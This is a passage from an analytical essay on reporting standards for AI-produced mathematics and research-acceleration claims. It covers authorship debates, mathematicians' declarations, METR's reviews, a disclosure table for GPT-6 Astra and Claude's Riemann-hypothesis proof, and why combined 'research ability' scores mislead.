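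The labels still depend on what participants choose to report. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their models' contributions. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians do too, because crediting AI brings a paper much more attention. Publishing the most important prompts and outputs would let readers judge the AI's contribution for themselves.

Companies also disagree about who should sign a paper. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind's Aletheia papers list only human authors. Feng and colleagues argue that an author has to answer for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only people can do this.

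None of these practices shows how the work was divided. The eigenweights paper has a human author although AI produced all of its mathematics, and a company's signature doesn't show who chose the problem and wrote the prompts. It would be better to name at least one person who takes responsibility and to describe the AI's contribution separately, as the interaction cards do. Tao suggests a stricter rule, that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Applied to AI proofs, this rule would keep some correct results unpublished until somebody understood them. It seems better to publish them with a clear statement that nobody can explain them yet.

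### What mathematicians have asked for

The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which had 4,443 signatories by July. The declaration recommends that every paper include a section on the tools and computing its authors used. It also recommends that authors look for the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result and state openly if they cannot trace it, and that only people receive credit and bear responsibility. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the declaration but commented that allowing only human authors was already unrealistic.

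The declaration is much less specific about companies. Its working group criticises results that appear in press releases or blog posts without a research paper. But it directly requests only that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards expected of other mathematicians and leave employees free to speak openly about company policies. A company that works without outside mathematicians could reasonably conclude that the request doesn't apply to it.

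In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao published on his blog, that companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to bring new insights, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. The medalists write that hurried announcements leave no time to explain the new ideas properly or credit earlier work. More than 7,000 people had signed the statement within a week.

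Better reporting would not satisfy the medallists, because a company could disclose every prompt and still solve problems faster than anyone can understand the solutions. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with very long human ones. Whichever side is right, the people interpreting these proofs will need the references, the prompts and an honest description of what has been checked.

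OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent, unpaid group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Martin Hairer, a member who had also signed the medallists' statement, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that the members accepted no limits on their public statements apart from confidentiality.

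The group received more than 600 replies to its survey of mathematicians and published its recommendations on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later, and its advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

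The request about unreleased models also matters for measurement, because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model they cannot use. A company that continues the practice could at least name the model version, and then run the released version on the same problems.

### Claims about a company's own research

Outsiders cannot check a claim of faster research by reading a proof. METR's practice is the best available model for reporting such claims. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tries to mark every conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. In its later assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR was equally open about the company's redactions.

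For a separate report on the risks from AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control, so they couldn't change its conclusions. Readers know that METR saw more evidence than they can, though they still have to trust METR. It would also help to mark each number whose main supporting evidence is missing, such as METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic.

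A company that reports that its staff produce several times as much code as before should also report how it counted the code and how much of its researchers' time went on coding beforehand. Readers need these details because specialists disagree about what such a figure implies for the speed of research. When Thomas Kwa tried to work this out for a figure from Anthropic, he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. For staff surveys, the company should publish the questions and the number of replies. One of METR's objections to Anthropic's survey for the February report was that the questions were too coarse.

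### One test run and one breakthrough

The next table applies the list for open problems to GPT-6 Astra's official run on FrontierMath Erdős and to the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The last column relies on the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge's note and on what Anthropic published in August.

| What a reader needs | Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis |
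|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | All 68 listed, including 66 failures | One named problem; **missing:** what else Claude tried in the same period |
| Attempts at each problem | One, with later attempts reported separately | A failure in August, with about 650 ideas; **missing:** failed attempts in the successful project |
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours per problem | **Missing** |
| Prompts | Problem statements and agent software are public | Alpöge's recollections; **missing:** full transcripts |
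| Human help | None during the run | Alpöge chose the direction and supplied some of the ideas |
| Earlier work | No known solution in August 2026; **missing:** expert judgment of how new the ideas are | Stepanov's method and an October result by OpenAI |
| State of the proof | Accepted by Lean; **missing:** full expert accounts | Accepted by Lean and other checkers; **missing:** a complete human reading |

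Adamczewski and Bloom also report that, because of their pricing error, Astra's budget tool showed about $160 spent when the true figure was $300. The model might have paced its work differently if the tool had been accurate. They also disclose that technical failures cut short some of the additional attempts, which they did not count. These details help readers decide how far to trust the 3% score.

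The most important figures missing from the Riemann column are the budget and the number of failed attempts. Anthropic could probably supply both from its records. Because the proof is already public, publishing them would disclose little about how to find it.

### Three objections from companies

A company can publish the number of problems, the number of failures, the hours of human help and the name of the marker without revealing how its model works. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold training methods, and sometimes the software that manages a model's work. Prompts are a harder case, because a well-designed one may contain some of that know-how. A company that doesn't want to disclose its internal computing costs can instead use the prices it charges customers, as OpenAI does when reporting its researchers' use of AI.

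Another objection is that disclosure could help rivals move faster. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's assessment. Even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits should take it seriously, since a faster race could leave less time for safety work. The objection applies to evidence about which research methods work, but not to the definition of progress, the dates of the baseline, the confidence interval or the number of staff who answered a survey.

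A list of unsolved problems could also help rivals by showing them what to work on. A company can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the list before it starts. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file would produce a different string. When the company releases the list with its results, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company didn't remove the problems it failed to solve.

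The time required is a fair objection to some of the checks. Specialists needed weeks to sort through Aletheia's 212 answers to Erdős problems, and a careful literature search for hundreds of results could take months. But reporting that nobody has done the search takes almost no time. A company can just as easily state whether Lean, an expert, another AI system or nobody has checked a proof. "Checked in Lean" should not be the only entry, because Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice rather than a replacement.

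Independent testers don't always publish failures either. In June 2026 Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts at its open problems, without giving a reason in its announcement. Publishing the number of runs on each problem would restore most of the lost information.

### Why these results should stay separate

Companies should not combine these results into a single score for a model's "research ability", because the score would depend mostly on which tests they included. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 70% in the October round of First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Its average is 57% with the Erdős problems and 84% without them.

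No choice of weights can turn these results into a meaningful combined score, because they are in different units. A time horizon is a task length, an acceleration is a ratio of two speeds, and an open-problem score is the fraction solved from a set of problems somebody selected. An average also can't make up for parts of research that none of its tests cover. If people chose the question in every test, a perfect combined score is no evidence that the model can choose one itself.

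A single number would also be easy to target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target, and Tao applies this to mathematics. Solving hard problems used to go together with developing theories and training students, so mathematicians could treat it as a sign of general progress. Tao expects AI to separate these goals, partly because companies earn publicity from results that are easy to measure. Similarly, a company rewarded for a higher "research ability" score would improve whichever component was easiest to raise, probably one that can be checked automatically.

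The best counterexample is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has helped forecasters compare models released years apart. It works because its benchmarks overlap enough to put models on a common scale, and because Epoch AI presents it as a measure of general capability. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the assumptions behind a similar scale. Using such an index to claim that a model can do research would also require assuming that progress on its benchmarks carries over to choosing questions and judging results.

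Labels can cause the same trouble as numbers. OpenAI's label "automated research intern" combines task length, human direction and usefulness. A more informative announcement would give the share of tasks its agents finished at each length, how often people stepped in, and how many sessions the company left out because it couldn't tell whether they had succeeded.
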